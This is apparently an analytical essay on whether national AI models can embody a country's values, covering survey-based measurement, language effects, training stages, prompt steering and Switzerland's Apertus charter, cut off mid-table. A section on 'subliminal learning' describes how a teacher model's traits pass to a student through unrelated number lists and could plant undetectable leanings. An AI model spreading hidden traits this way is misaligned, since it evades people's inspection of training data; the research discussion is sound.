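But the comparison with people probably overstates the models' consistency. Moore and colleagues generally compared the probabilities that a model gave to each answer, whereas each person had to pick one. Someone who is torn over euthanasia and changes her answer counts as reversing completely, while a model whose probability for an answer falls from 55% to 45% counts as barely changing. A model that always gave both answers equal probability would look perfectly consistent, although it had no view. Moore and colleagues therefore treat consistency as necessary but not sufficient for having a value.

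#### Order, format and the missing neutral option

Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Randomness, Not Representation*, compared the size of these instabilities with real differences between countries. They gave five models, including GPT-4o and Mistral Large, 180 survey questions that people in 15 countries had answered. They sometimes reversed the order of the options or asked for an option's number instead of its text. They converted all answers to a scale from 0 to 1, on which countries typically differed from the average by 0.114 (the standard deviation).

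Changing the format often moved a model's answers by more than the typical difference between countries. The difference between France and Germany is probably smaller than that typical difference, because the 15 countries also included Nigeria, Japan and Pakistan. A test this sensitive to format therefore has little chance of detecting a specifically French stance.

A model's apparent values may largely disappear when researchers correct for the order and labels of the answer options. *Probable but Not Valid* (2026) summarises earlier work in which this correction moved models' survey answers toward an even spread, which is what random choice would produce.

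Khan and colleagues also re-examined a widely discussed finding by Mazeika and colleagues that GPT-4o values lives in some countries more than in others. They asked GPT-4o to compare 11 countries in pairs. It favoured some countries on a four-point scale with no neutral option. When they added "no preference" as a fifth option, it chose that answer for every pair.

They conclude that the method of asking largely created the preference. This seems right as a criticism of claims about deep-seated bias, but the forced answers are still evidence of which way a model leans when it has to choose. That matters for a system that allocates scarce ambulances, which has no neutral option. Developers of a national model would have to decide whether they care about its answers when it can stay neutral or when it must choose.

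#### The task around the question

Users rarely ask a model to state its values, but the kind of text they ask it to write may affect which values it expresses. *LLMs Contain Multitudes* (Trhlik, O'Flynn et al., 2026) tested this with more than a million forced choices by five models. Each model compared 15 countries on various traits and chose between 50 outcomes from six areas. In one condition, the model made a plain comparison. In the others, it made its choice while writing a news article, a Reddit post, a school essay or a video script.

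The kind of text a model was writing changed its choices far more than rewording the prompt did. It also changed how strongly the models generally favoured richer countries. For a typical pair of outcomes, the highest exchange rate across the five conditions was 2.47 times the lowest. For example, a model that treated one life in country A as worth two in country B when writing a news article might treat it as worth about five when writing a Reddit post.

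One could object that a good writer also adapts to the genre, and that a Reddit post expresses the views of the kind of person who writes on Reddit. In Marks and colleagues' account, the model may be playing another character. The objection has some merit, but it does little to support the case for national models, since people would mostly use a French model to write things.

Trhlik and colleagues also found that the broad order of the models' priorities across the six areas stayed the same when the task changed, but the finer rankings within each area varied. France, Germany and Italy probably agree on most broad priorities, so any differences between them are likely to lie in the finer rankings, where the models were least stable.

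#### Loaded questions, objections and real decisions

Users also put their own politics into their questions. *Framing the Narrative* (2026) reports that politically contested terms shifted the stance of models' answers by 0.88 points on the study's scale, and that a political assumption built into the question shifted it by 1.22 points. Some models' answers switched sides. People react to loaded questions too, but a model with a commitment should at least recognize when two differently worded questions are about the same policy.

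Models may resist open argument better. *Progressive in Principle, Centrist in Practice* cites a finding by Kabir and colleagues that models kept their original stance on up to 95% of topics when users argued against it.

In the same article, Joel Barmettler tests whether models' stated principles predict their decisions. He gave models a questionnaire that Swiss voters use to find candidates who share their views. He also asked leading models to vote on 48 Swiss referendums, using the official summaries. Models agreed most with left-wing parties on the questionnaire, but with centre and centre-right parties on the referendums. A model's position on the questionnaire did not predict its votes.

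Grok voted No on 94% of the referendums and Mistral Large on 83%. Both rejected progressive proposals about as often as conservative ones, which fits a bias toward the status quo better than any ideology. The comparison covers only eight models, and a yes-or-no vote is cruder than the questionnaire's four-point scale. The result is still a useful warning for anyone who plans to certify a model's values with a questionnaire.

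### Does a model adopt a country's values along with its language?

If a model expressed French values whenever it was asked in French, a country would need only a model that knew its language well. Barmettler tested the effect of language by giving the models each referendum in German, French, Italian and Romansh, using the government's own texts. GPT-5.4 gave the same answer in all four languages on 97.9% of the referendums, and Mistral Large did so on 50%. Mistral answered Yes to 17% of the proposals in German, 19% in French, 38% in Italian and 82% in Romansh, although it refused to answer 42% of the time in Romansh, which has about 60,000 regular speakers.

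These shifts did not follow the real differences between German-speaking and French-speaking Switzerland. But with only 48 referendums, Barmettler had little more than an even chance of detecting a modest correlation.

In *Multilingual large language models and cultural diversity*, Vicario, Bilancini and Boncinelli (2026) reached a similar result for a larger set of countries. They gave GPT-4o-mini moral questions from the World Values Survey and its European counterpart, in the languages interviewers had used in each country. The model's answers varied with the language but did not reproduce the differences between populations. For instance, its answers condemned tax evasion, fare dodging and bribery almost completely in every language, while people's views varied between countries. The result comes from one older, fairly small model.

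In the broadest comparison, Amayuelas and colleagues tested 11 models in 16 languages on 14 topics. Language accounted for 62% of the systematic variation in where a model's neutral text fell between the two sides of a topic, and the choice of model accounted for 12%. The pattern was similar in all the models but did not match known cultural differences between countries any better than chance. No language shifted the text in the same direction on every topic.

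Both percentages exclude the 88% of total variation that came from wording the prompt ten different ways for the same topic, language and model. Differences between models account for less than 2% of the total. Choosing a French model over an American one would therefore matter very little by this measure, though the measure may miss differences in how models present the two sides. All the models received the same translated phrases, so a slightly loaded phrase in Greek would look like an effect of the Greek language.

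A model may still know more about a country when prompted in that country's language, but the evidence for this is also mixed. *Large language models underestimate and partly misrepresent cultural variation in everyday norms* (2026) examines this kind of knowledge through models' estimates of what people in various societies consider appropriate. Prompts in local languages sometimes made the estimates differ more between societies, but did not consistently make them more accurate.

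### Refusals and memorised surveys

Refusals can distort a survey because they are most common where values differ most. In the study by Wightman and colleagues, refusal rates ranged from 0.8% for Mistral Large to 20.8% for Claude Opus 4.7. To make the scores comparable, the researchers left out eight questions that at least one model would not answer, most of them on controversial topics or particular institutions. This also removed some of the questions where a national stance would be easiest to see.

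They also repeated each question 20 times. Claude Opus 4.6 departed from its most common answer about once in 20 attempts, and DeepSeek V4 about five times. They used each model's most common answer, which makes both models appear to hold one firm position.

It is harder to check whether a model is answering from memory. Wightman and colleagues think that current models have very likely memorised the World Values Survey's questions and published results, though they did not test this. A model that recalls the average French answer could repeat it without tending to apply that view elsewhere. Its answer would then show knowledge of French opinion, even if it looked like a stance.

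GPT-5.4's votes matched the actual outcome of 97.9% of the referendums, and it might have remembered those outcomes from news reports. To test for memory, Barmettler took the models whose release dates he knew and compared referendums held before and after release. The match rate was not significantly lower for the later ones. But Llama and Command A, for example, had only eight later referendums each, too few to rule memory out.

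### What a test of commitment would have to show

Suppose a developer claimed that a model had a French commitment to the neutrality of state schools. A convincing test would have to show that:

1. The model's ordinary answers favour neutrality without any instruction to speak for France.
2. They still do so when researchers reword the question, reverse the options, add a neutral one and repeat the request many times. Any remaining movement should be smaller than the difference between the countries under comparison.
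3. The model takes the same side in English, German and Italian as in French.
4. It keeps to that side when a user merely objects or asks a loaded question, though a good new argument may change its answer.
5. The same principle guides its work when nobody asks for an opinion, for example when it drafts school rules or summarises a court case for parents.
6. It applies the principle to cases that it cannot have memorised, such as a newly invented school dispute.
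7. Models from other countries answer differently on the same tests, and the difference runs in the direction in which French opinion or law actually differs from theirs. Without this, the model might have a commitment, but there would be no reason to call it French.

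## At which stages of training could national values enter?

A government that wanted a model to pass these tests could influence the pretraining text, the example answers, the human ratings, the written principles that developers use to score answers, or the system prompt of the finished model. The resources required fall steeply from the first to the last, from weeks of computing on hundreds of chips to writing a paragraph of text. It is less clear whether the effect on values also falls.

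### Pretraining text

A country can change which texts developers collect, how strictly they filter them and how many times they train the model on each one. The last, called weighting, is the simplest way to make a model more German or more Italian, because developers can sort text by language far more easily than by country or outlook.

The supply is very uneven. mC4, a cleaned collection of web pages, contains just over 6.3 trillion tokens. The counts below come from *Training Bilingual LMs with Data Constraints in the Targeted Language* (2024), and the other columns are calculated from them.

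| Language | Tokens | Share of mC4 | English tokens for each token |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 2,700 billion | 43% | 1 |
| German | 350 billion | 5.6% | 7.7 |
| French | 320 billion | 5.1% | 8.4 |
| Italian | 160 billion | 2.5% | 17 |

Suppose an Italian developer wants Italian to make up 15% of the training text. The size of the whole training text is then:

total tokens = Italian tokens available × number of readings ÷ Italian share

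If the developer uses each page once, the 160 billion Italian tokens make up 15% of a total of about 1.1 trillion, so the developer has to leave out five sixths of the collection. To keep the total at 6.3 trillion, the developer would have to use every Italian page about six times. A German developer with the same target would need to use each German page fewer than three times. For a model trained half on Italian, the developer has to either accept a total of only 320 billion tokens or use each Italian page about twenty times. A smaller total generally makes a weaker model, and a page teaches less each time it is repeated, so the developer gives up some general ability to include more Italian.

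*A Sovereign, Open-Source Foundation Model for German and English* (Droste, Fitzek and colleagues, 2026) reports that the team behind the German model Soofi S raised German to 15.3% of the text for the second phase of pretraining, a pool of 6.3 trillion tokens. That is about 960 billion German tokens, nearly three times all the German in mC4. The total counts a page each time it is repeated, so the team must have used collections larger than mC4, repeated pages, or both.

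However, a language's share of the training text can be misleading, because it can fall even when the amount of text in that language doesn't. In one series of mixtures in *Revisiting Multilingual Data Mixtures in Language Model Pretraining* (2025), German stays at about 6.2 billion tokens but falls from 5.5% to 2.7% of the text, only because the researchers add English. The growth of English also lowers the shares of other languages in newer web collections. Oepen, Arefev and colleagues (2025) count 584 billion French tokens in *HPLT 3.0*, far more than in mC4, but these make up only about 2% of the collection because English has grown to 16 trillion.

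Developers already use weighting to favour some languages. MrBERT, a model for analysing text rather than writing it, was trained on three times as many Spanish tokens as German ones, according to *MrBERT* (2026). The web has similar amounts of both languages. *FineWeb2* (2025), which describes a widely used multilingual web collection, counts about 262 billion words each in Spanish and German. The Swiss team instead kept the languages of that collection in their natural proportions, according to *Apertus* (2025). The Italian model EngGPT2 also uses the collection for its German, French, Italian, Portuguese and Spanish text, according to *EngGPT2* (2026), so sovereign models from different countries can learn from many of the same pages.

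It is also doubtful how much of this text conveys national values. Oepen and colleagues found that in the larger European languages, pages meant to sell something are often at least as common as news and other narrative. French speakers who inspected a sample of the French pages marked about one in six as unnatural, for example because it consisted of keywords for search engines or obvious machine translation. Doubling the weight of French would also double the weight of these pages and of pages from Belgium and Québec. A government interested in values would do better to give extra weight to particular sources, such as parliamentary debates, court judgments, school textbooks and newspapers.

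The evidence that any of this changes a model's values is mostly indirect. Buyl and colleagues, for instance, observed a shift between languages, but a developer can't infer from it what would happen if the German share of the training text rose from 5% to 15%. Soofi S could help answer this because it has exactly the same architecture as Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Nano. Droste and colleagues compare the two models to isolate the effect of their German and English data on ability. An obvious next step would be to ask both models questions about values, though their training texts differ in more than the amount of German.

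Pretraining Soofi S took about 253,000 chip-hours on up to 512 Nvidia chips between 24 March and 13 May 2026. Even at an assumed price of $5 per chip-hour, that is about $1.3 million, a small part of the project's €20 million. But Soofi S was unusually cheap to train because it uses only about 3 billion of its 30 billion parameters for each token. A country that wanted to compete with the largest American models would pay far more. If it disliked the resulting values, it would have to repeat the run or try to correct them later.

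### Example answers

Example answers are much cheaper, and there is better evidence that they affect a model's stances. Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025), in *Value Drifts*, followed small versions of Meta's Llama 3 and Alibaba's Qwen 3 through post-training, testing them at regular intervals. They used 550 questions on 11 contested topics, such as "Should we close the gates and stop immigration?" Each time, the model answered every question five times in its own words. GPT-4o then estimated the probability that each answer supported the topic, opposed it or stayed neutral. The model's value on a topic *T* is the set of three averages:

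v(*T*) = (mean probability of support, of neutrality, of opposition)

The drift is the change in one of these averages between two points in training.

The researchers trained the same pretrained models on two public sets of examples. WildChat contains real conversations between people and GPT-3.5, and Alpaca contains machine-written tasks with answers. On immigration, WildChat raised the smallest Llama's average neutrality by 0.38, while Alpaca raised its support by 0.15 and its neutrality by only 0.01. Both results fit the training examples, since 72.3% of the relevant WildChat answers were neutral and 67% of the relevant Alpaca answers were supportive. The people who made these sets wanted to teach models to follow instructions, not to give them a view on immigration.

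The change also came early. Llama was close to its most neutral point after 9% of the training on WildChat. The training went through the examples three times, so at that point the model had been trained on only about a quarter of them.

A country with a modest budget could hire teachers, lawyers and journalists to write answers to contested questions and add them to a larger public set of examples. EuroLLM's set has 10.6 million examples, so ten thousand French answers would make up about a thousandth of it. They might still determine the model's stance on secularism in schools, because most of the other examples probably don't address that subject.

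But Bhatia and colleagues measured only the stances that models expressed, using mainly English examples and models with at most eight billion parameters. They did not test whether a new stance survives an objection or guides the model in an unfamiliar case, so their results don't show that example answers can create a commitment.

### Ratings and reward models

Training on raters' preferences usually follows the example answers. Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, give a formula that this kind of training approximates:

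new probability of an answer ∝ old probability × exp(β × reward)

Here ∝ means "proportional to", the reward is the reward model's score for the answer, and β sets how strongly the training follows the scores. Suppose that, before this stage, a model defends the French headscarf rule in 5% of its answers and criticises it in 95%. To make the two equally likely, the rewards have to multiply the odds of a defence by 19. If raters care only about clarity and politeness, both kinds of answer get similar rewards and the odds barely change.

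Bhatia and colleagues found something similar with two popular sets of ratings. They describe the resulting drift as minimal. That fits abortion, where no average moved by more than 0.13 with the first set, but it fits climate change less well, where support rose by up to 0.27. In the ratings, they found that the preferred and rejected answers differed mostly in style and seldom in stance.

The researchers therefore built a dataset of opposing answers. A model answered each of 9,453 prompts once from each side, and the researchers marked the same side as preferred throughout. The effect depended on the training method. With DPO, which learns directly from the pairs, average support for immigration rose by 0.53 when the supportive answers were preferred. When the opposing answers were preferred, the model moved only part of the way towards opposition, because it had started with a low probability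 of opposing immigration. With PPO, which uses a separate reward model and penalises movement away from the starting model, stances barely changed in either direction.

A country that pays for ordinary helpfulness ratings may therefore change its model's values very little, even if every rater is French. The raters need pairs of answers that differ in the values they express, and the example answers should already lean towards the intended values.

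The reward model can also add leanings that the raters never had. Developers usually make one by training an existing language model further. Christian and colleagues examined ten leading reward models built on Google's Gemma or Meta's Llama. They asked questions such as what, in one word, is the greatest thing ever, and had each model score every token in its vocabulary as an answer. In the group's earlier work, a Gemma-based model gave its highest scores to variations of "Love" and a Llama-based one to variations of "Freedom", although the same developer had trained both on the same ratings.

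Across 54 versions of the question, Llama-based reward models ranked words about individual achievement higher, while Gemma-based ones ranked words about relationships higher. Christian and colleagues found the same difference in the pretrained versions of Llama and Gemma, before any post-training. This is good evidence that pretraining gives models lasting leanings, though it does not show which texts caused them.

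They then trained their own reward models on identical ratings. With about 77,000 pairs, the gap between Llama and Gemma narrowed during the first third of training and then stopped closing. Countering the difference took roughly 100,000 pairs, and even that many did not bring reward models based on Qwen into line with the other two. If a rater can judge twenty pairs an hour, 100,000 pairs take 5,000 hours, which France, Germany or Italy could easily afford. But that work would correct only one pair of leanings between two particular models.

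One-word answers may be weak evidence of how a model would advise a head teacher, and a preference for freedom or love does not amount to a political programme. Still, Llama and Gemma both come from American companies, so their different answers again suggest that there is no single set of American values for a European team to avoid.

### Written principles

Developers can also replace human raters with a language model that scores answers against a charter, as the Apertus team did with a charter written for Switzerland. Writing a charter costs almost nothing compared with pretraining, and citizens can read it and object to it, which they can hardly do with 100,000 ratings.

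The experiments of Bhatia and colleagues suggest that a charter will change a model's stances only if opposing answers score differently under it. A principle such as "be respectful and balanced" would give a good defence and a good criticism of the headscarf rule about the same score, while "treat the neutrality of state schools as a weighty reason" would score the defence higher. By this standard, a promise to respect European values is too vague to train a model on, because both answers could be presented as respecting them.

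A language model also has to interpret the charter when it scores answers. Scoring models may have leanings from their own pretraining, as reward models do, so two of them might apply the same French principle differently. A developer could check for this by having several models from different countries score the same answers and sending those with conflicting scores to people.

### How foreign values enter a home-built model

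The cheapest way to build a national model is to download a foreign one and train it further. The national team then controls only the later stages. Results from Bhatia and colleagues suggest that these stages can set a model's stance on the topics that the examples cover, but results from Christian and colleagues suggest that leanings from the original model can survive much further training. Christian and colleagues also cite Murthy and colleagues, who found that differences between base models narrowed during post-training but did not disappear. A French team that started from Llama could probably change its answers about headscarves, but might leave Llama's leanings in place on many questions the team had not thought to include.

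Borrowing an architecture creates some technical dependence but gives little reason to worry about values. An architecture specifies which calculations a model performs, and contains no text or opinions before training starts. The Soofi team, for example, adopted Nvidia's design unchanged but trained its own weights.

Foreign models can still influence a model trained from scratch, even before post-training. In the last phase of EuroLLM's pretraining, the developers included questions with answers written by Gemma, Llama and Qwen, and used Qwen to judge which answers were best. *EuroLLM-22B* also describes a filter that rates web pages from 0 to 5 for educational quality. The developers took material rated by a filter for English pages, translated it into the other languages and trained their own filter on the result. A standard of educational quality first applied to English pages therefore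 helped determine which French, German and Italian pages the model was trained on, and in which phase. The filter may only remove rubbish, but it could also give low ratings to kinds of writing that are more common in one country's schools than in another's. Comparing the rejected pages with the accepted ones would be a good way to find out.

Example answers can openly pass on another model's stance. Bhatia and colleagues think training on WildChat made models neutral because GPT-3.5, which wrote its answers, tended to be evasive on contested questions. Developers who use WildChat to teach a French model to converse may also teach it the caution of an older American model. They can at least detect this by reading the answers.

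#### Traits hidden in unrelated data

A model might also pick up traits from data that seem unrelated to them. Cloud and colleagues reported this effect in 2025 and called it subliminal learning. In a typical experiment, researchers tell a "teacher" model that it loves cats and ask it to continue lists of three-digit numbers. They keep only the correctly formatted numbers and train a "student" model on them. The student then sometimes names the cat when asked for its favourite animal. If political leanings spread in the same way, a European team could import them by training on another model's arithmetic exercises, and nobody could find them by reading the exercises.

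Subliminal learning seems too fragile to be a major concern for national models. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, tested it mainly on small versions of Qwen and Gemma. LoRA is an inexpensive training method that leaves a model's original weights unchanged and learns a limited correction to them, whose size depends on a setting called the rank. Transfer was usually strongest at middle ranks and weak at very low or high ones, and it disappeared when the researchers trained all of the model's weights.

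The transfer also depended on the system prompt. In one experiment, Qwen was trained on numbers generated by a wolf-loving teacher model, with a system prompt that identified Qwen as ChatGPT. With the same prompt at test time, 97.9% of its answers mentioned wolves, up from 8.9% before training. The figure was 13% without a system prompt and below 1% with Qwen's usual one.

On present evidence, this effect therefore poses little risk to a team that trains all of its model's weights, though a team that adapts a foreign model with LoRA has somewhat more reason to check for it. But a favourite animal is much simpler than a view of secularism, and a model is far more likely to acquire foreign values through ordinary imitation of other models' answers.

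### Steering a finished model

Steering requires no training. In *Personalization, Personas, and Forecasting in Value Alignment*, Wedgwood, Thaker and colleagues (2026) tested it on four models with 101 questions from the World Values Survey. They used 13 language-country pairs, including Arabic with Egypt, English with Britain and French with Canada. None involved France, Germany or Italy.

They asked each question in four ways. One prompt gave only the question, in the local language. Another added that the user came from the country. The third told the model to answer as if it came from there itself, and the fourth asked it to predict how someone from there would answer. The researchers compared each answer with the model's ordinary answer in English:

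gain = distance from the English answer to people's answers − distance from the prompted answer to people's answers

The distances run from 0 to 1. On an ordered scale, the distance is the average gap between the model's answer and the answers people gave. A positive gain means the prompt moved the model closer to the country's answers.

| Model | Local language only | User's country | Role play | Prediction |
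|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | −0.005 | 0.007 | 0.031 | 0.073 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | −0.010 | 0.018 | 0.019 | 0.019 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.012 | 0.038 | 0.059 | 0.075 |
| Qwen3-235B | −0.034 | −0.007 | 0.020 | 0.034 |

The English answers were on average between 0.31 and 0.37 away from people's answers, so even the best prompts reduced the distance by only about a fifth. No prompt could have eliminated it because, as with the alignment score, no single answer can match a divided population.

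Asking for a prediction worked best for three of the four models. But a model can use knowledge of Egypt to predict what Egyptians would answer without taking a stance of its own. A ministry that wants a model to advise pupils in a French spirit needs something closer to role play, which produced smaller gains for those three models. Tao and colleagues also used role play in an earlier study, from 2024. They told GPT models to answer as an average human being from a given country and placed the answers on a map of the world's cultures drawn from survey data. The newer results suggest that role play can understate a model's knowledge of a country.

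The gains also varied greatly by country. They were largest in places such as Jordan, Egypt, India and China, where people's answers differ from the models' usual ones on several subjects, especially religion. They were smallest in Britain, Canada and the United States. Asking GPT-5.4 for a prediction gained only 0.010 for Britain and 0.018 for Canada, and the same prompt moved Qwen's answers further from people's in all three countries. Gains this small are hard to distinguish from chance, because the total number of answers implies that the researchers recorded only one for each combination of model, prompt, country and question.

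Wedgwood and colleagues conclude that models handle large, familiar contrasts better than fine distinctions between similar countries. The models did worst on questions about democracy, such as trust in institutions and the fairness of elections. France, Germany and Italy probably have more in common with Britain and Canada on these questions than with Jordan. If so, telling a model to answer like a German rather than a French person may change its answers without making them more accurate.

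### What companies let a country change

A country that steers a company's model also has to follow that company's rules. OpenAI set out its rules in *Making AI work for everyone, everywhere* (February 2026), published as part of a programme that offers governments adapted versions of its models. The company says these versions should respect local laws and reflect "cultural norms and values". In Estonia, it is piloting a version of ChatGPT for students that incorporates the local curriculum and teaching methods.

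The limits come from OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), a public description of how OpenAI wants its models to behave, which it trains them to follow. The document includes red lines for all uses of the models. For instance, no government may use them for persecution or mass surveillance, or to undermine participation in civic life.

OpenAI applies stricter rules to its own public products, such as ChatGPT. Adapting them to a country may affect language or tone, but "cannot change the substance or balance of facts presented". If a law requires ChatGPT to omit something, ChatGPT must tell the user in each affected answer what kind of information is missing and why. It must also identify anything added. In a separate explanation of the Model Spec, OpenAI promises never to use system messages in these products to intentionally compromise objectivity.

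OpenAI's rules for local versions of ChatGPT leave plenty of room for national knowledge. A French version could explain *laïcité* before mentioning American ideas of religious freedom, and use examples from French schools. It is less clear whether it could say that France's headscarf rule is right, because the rules ban changing facts but don't directly cover moral judgments. But OpenAI also says that no local version may override its principle of an objective point of view, which makes an official French stance unlikely.

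A ministry that built its own service on OpenAI's models would have more freedom. The red lines would still apply, but the additional promises about ChatGPT would not, and the ministry could write a system prompt that favoured the French rule. OpenAI defends this latitude by arguing that if its models obeyed only instructions it considered good for society, the company would be judging morality on a very broad scale. The ministry would still depend on a document that OpenAI says it continuously refines, and that the company could change without French consent.

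## What happened when Switzerland wrote its values into a model?

The clearest documented attempt to train a country's values into a language model is Swiss. In September 2025, two federal universities, ETH Zurich and EPFL, and the Swiss National Supercomputing Centre (CSCS) released Apertus, a pair of models with 8 and 70 billion parameters. They published the weights, training data, code and a charter, so outsiders can trace how the charter's principles were worded and used in training. In *Apertus*, an article from the Università della Svizzera italiana, Andrea-Emilio Rizzoli, who directs an AI institute there, said the aim was for the models' answers to "align with the principles of Swiss democracy". The developers changed how they used the charter in version 1.5, which they released in July 2026.

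### Sixty-eight clauses, about eight of them Swiss

The Swiss AI Charter has 68 numbered clauses, grouped into 11 articles of three to nine clauses each. It draws on Switzerland's neutrality, consensus-building, federalism, multilingualism and respect for cultural diversity, according to *Democratizing Open and Compliant LLMs for Global Language Environments* (Hernández-Cano, Hägele and colleagues, 2025), the technical report on the model's first version.

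Most clauses describe a careful assistant rather than a country. The model should put accuracy above style, separate facts from opinions, admit when it doesn't know something, refuse to help with violence, protect personal data and leave final decisions to humans. Any democracy could accept these clauses, and American companies train their models toward much the same goals. On a generous count, eight clauses are recognisably Swiss:

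| Clause | What the model should do | Swiss tradition behind it |
|---|---|---|
| 3.5 | Respect linguistic diversity | Four national languages |
| 3.7 | Avoid taking sides too soon, so that it can mediate | Neutrality |
| 3.9 | Favour compromises that preserve everyone's dignity | Consensus |
| 4.7 | Support humanitarian efforts while staying neutral | Neutrality |
| 7.1 | Seek consensus rather than winner-take-all outcomes | Consensus |
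| 7.2 | Value good relations above winning an argument | Consensus |
| 7.5 | Prefer local and decentralised solutions | Federalism |
| 7.6 | Encourage careful steps rather than abrupt change | Gradual reform |

Even these are distinctively Swiss mainly in combination. Belgium and Canada also have several official languages, Germany is also a federation, and the EU treaties include the principle behind clause 7.5, that the lowest suitable level of government should decide.

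The eight clauses could still change an answer. Suppose a user asks whether state schools should allow headscarves. France has one national law on this. Under the charter, a model should prefer local solutions and, by clause 5.5, the least invasive option that achieves the aim. By this standard, the best answer might be to let each canton or school decide and to restrict pupils as little as possible. That answer would be Swiss in that the cantons run Switzerland's schools, and a French head teacher could reasonably disagree with it.

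But all eight clauses concern how to handle disagreement, reflecting the country's habits of compromise, and none commits the model to a particular outcome. The developers left out Switzerland's most contested decisions, such as the ban on new minarets that voters added to the constitution in 2009. The preamble describes the charter as rooted in "Switzerland's constitutional values", yet no clause specifies whether a model should defend that ban, and clause 3.1, which warns against privileging one culture, seems to count against it.

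### What the survey of Swiss residents can show

To check the charter, the developers recruited 163 Swiss residents through a laboratory at ETH Zurich and Prolific, a website for paid survey participants. About 88% passed an attention check. Participants read the articles in random order and rated how far chatbots should follow each one on a five-point scale. Hernández-Cano and colleagues report average agreement of 97.3%, although the eleven rates in their table average 96.4%. The lowest rate was 92.6%, for the article on leaving medical, legal and financial advice to licensed professionals.

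These rates exclude everyone who answered "neutral" or "unsure". If we include them, the lowest rate is 86%, for the article on long-term thinking. Article 7, on collective decisions, contains half of the Swiss clauses, and its rate is 87.5%.

The Swiss residents who took part also ranked the charter's articles by importance. They put the article on verified facts and sound reasoning far ahead and also ranked those on preventing harm and human control highly, none of which is particularly Swiss. Article 7 was among the three they ranked relatively low.

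The developers conclude that the charter "captures shared Swiss values". Their survey gives some evidence that the values are shared, though the sample was small and participants judged whole articles rather than single clauses. It does not show that the values are distinctively Swiss, because the developers asked nobody outside Switzerland. People in Lyon or Ohio might agree just as strongly that a chatbot should be accurate and prevent harm. A better test would ask people in several countries about the same articles, or have participants choose between competing principles, such as local solutions and one rule for the whole country.

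The developers say they plan to open the charter to wider participation. *Living constitutions* (Beltoft, Vistrup and colleagues, 2026) proposes a procedure for citizens and developers to keep revising such a document.

### From the charter to the training

The developers used the charter in three ways in the first version of Apertus. They trained the model on about four million example answers, 226 of which were based on the charter. They then used the charter to score answers in the next stage of training, and summarised it in the system prompt they recommended for chatbots.

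#### Sorting the prompts

For the scoring stage, the developers took a public collection of prompts and had Alibaba's Qwen3-32B sort them into uncontroversial prompts, which have an objective answer (maths problems, for example), and controversial ones, whose answers depend on ideology (such as whether parents should be able to withdraw their children from certain lessons). They then added prompts from two other collections, one of toxic conversations and one of value-laden ones, which brought the totals to 380,537 uncontroversial and 72,698 controversial prompts.

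Qwen's sorting was fairly rough. The developers compared it with 800 labels from volunteers at the two universities, and it matched them 73% of the time. The volunteers agreed unanimously on only 52% of the items. Mistakes matter because the developers applied the charter only to the controversial prompts. For the others, 84% of the total, they used a ready-made reward model that a Chinese company had built on Meta's Llama. If Qwen classed a question about values as uncontroversial, the answers were scored without the charter.

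#### Writing and scoring the answers

Two Llama models and three Qwen models then answered the controversial prompts, with system prompts that cast them as various invented people or as a character based on the charter. Apertus, which had already learned from the example answers, wrote ten more answers to each prompt.

Qwen3-32B was also the judge. It received the full charter, a question and an answer, and had to reply with one number from 1 (worst) to 9 (best). The developers took the probability *p* that Qwen gave to each number and calculated an average:

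score = 1 × *p*(1) + 2 × *p*(2) + … + 9 × *p*(9)

For example, if Qwen gave 7 a probability of 60% and 8 a probability of 40%, the score was 7.4. Qwen then compared the five highest-scoring answers in pairs to rank them more precisely.

#### Training on ranks

The training method, called quantile reward policy optimization (QRPO), replaces an answer's score with its rank among the ten answers from Apertus:

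rank = number of Apertus's ten answers that score no higher ÷ 10

The training then follows, in simplified form, the formula for training on ratings, with the rank in place of the reward:

new probability of an answer ∝ old probability × exp(β × rank)

An answer that scores at least as high as nine of the ten gets a rank of 0.9, whether it beats them by three points or by a hundredth of a point.

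Ranks make training more stable, but they can exaggerate small differences between scores that are supposed to express values. Each score covers all 68 clauses. If ten answers about headscarves are all accurate and polite, their scores might lie between 7.1 and 7.3, but the highest-scoring answer would still get a rank of 1 and the lowest a rank of 0.1. Where the charter gives little guidance, the order may therefore depend on Qwen's own leanings.

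### A Chinese judge for a Swiss charter

Schlag, one of the project's leaders, writes that Apertus was trained without direct human feedback and that open-weight models judged answers against the charter (Schlag, 2026). Swiss researchers wrote the principles, but a Chinese model judged which answers fitted them best, and many of those answers came from American and Chinese models.

The developers tested the judge by having Qwen lower the quality of a good answer in several steps, for instance by adding false dates, contradictions and typing errors. They then checked whether the scores fell accordingly. This test can show that Qwen recognises a bad answer, but not that it would prefer a Swiss answer to an equally well-written French one.

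Neutrality shows why this matters. After Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, Switzerland condemned the invasion and adopted the EU's sanctions, and the Swiss still disagree about whether this was compatible with their neutrality. A judge that scores answers about the war against clause 4.7 has to apply some interpretation of neutrality. Bladon and Bent found a preference for China in a small Qwen model, so it would be worth checking how the judge interprets the clause, though giving it the charter may reduce any such bias.

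The example answers are another possible source of foreign influence, since they included almost 300,000 conversations from WildChat. In experiments by Bhatia and colleagues, models learned caution from WildChat. If Apertus avoids taking sides, the reason could therefore be clause 3.7 or the WildChat conversations.

### How much the model knows about Switzerland

The developers also built SwitzerlandQA, a test with 9,167 multiple-choice questions in each of five languages. They took some questions from naturalisation exams and generated others from official material. The questions range from the country's highest mountain to the reason for Appenzell's excommunication in the early 15th century.

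Before post-training, Apertus-70B answered 60.2% of questions correctly, while Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B answered 72.7%. The chat versions were closer, with Apertus at 67.2% and Qwen at 70.0%, but Meta's Llama 3.3 scored 74.3%. The 70B version of Apertus 1.5 scores 69.8%, compared with 77.8% for Google's Gemma 4, which has fewer than half as many parameters.

Apertus does much better in Romansh, for which the developers prepared about 47,000 training examples. When translating from German into standard written Romansh, the 8B version of Apertus 1.5 scored 65.7 on a measure of overlap with a human translation, and Gemma 4 scored 49.3. This is good evidence that a national project can improve a model's command of a small language that large companies neglect. It is weaker evidence for French, German or Italian, which those companies have strong reasons to cover.

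SwitzerlandQA measures national knowledge rather than values, so Apertus's modest scores don't count against the charter.

### Did the charter change the answers?

In *Apertus 1.5*, Xu, Turki and colleagues (2026) tested the new models after each stage of post-training. Their charter score is the percentage of comparisons that a model's answers win under the charter, corrected for length.

| Last completed stage | 8B: charter | 8B: SwitzerlandQA | 70B: charter | 70B: SwitzerlandQA |
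|---|---|---|---|---|
| Example answers | 33.4 | 65.7 | 41.7 | 68.5 |
| Tasks with checkable answers | 34.3 | 64.4 | 50.9 | 67.6 |
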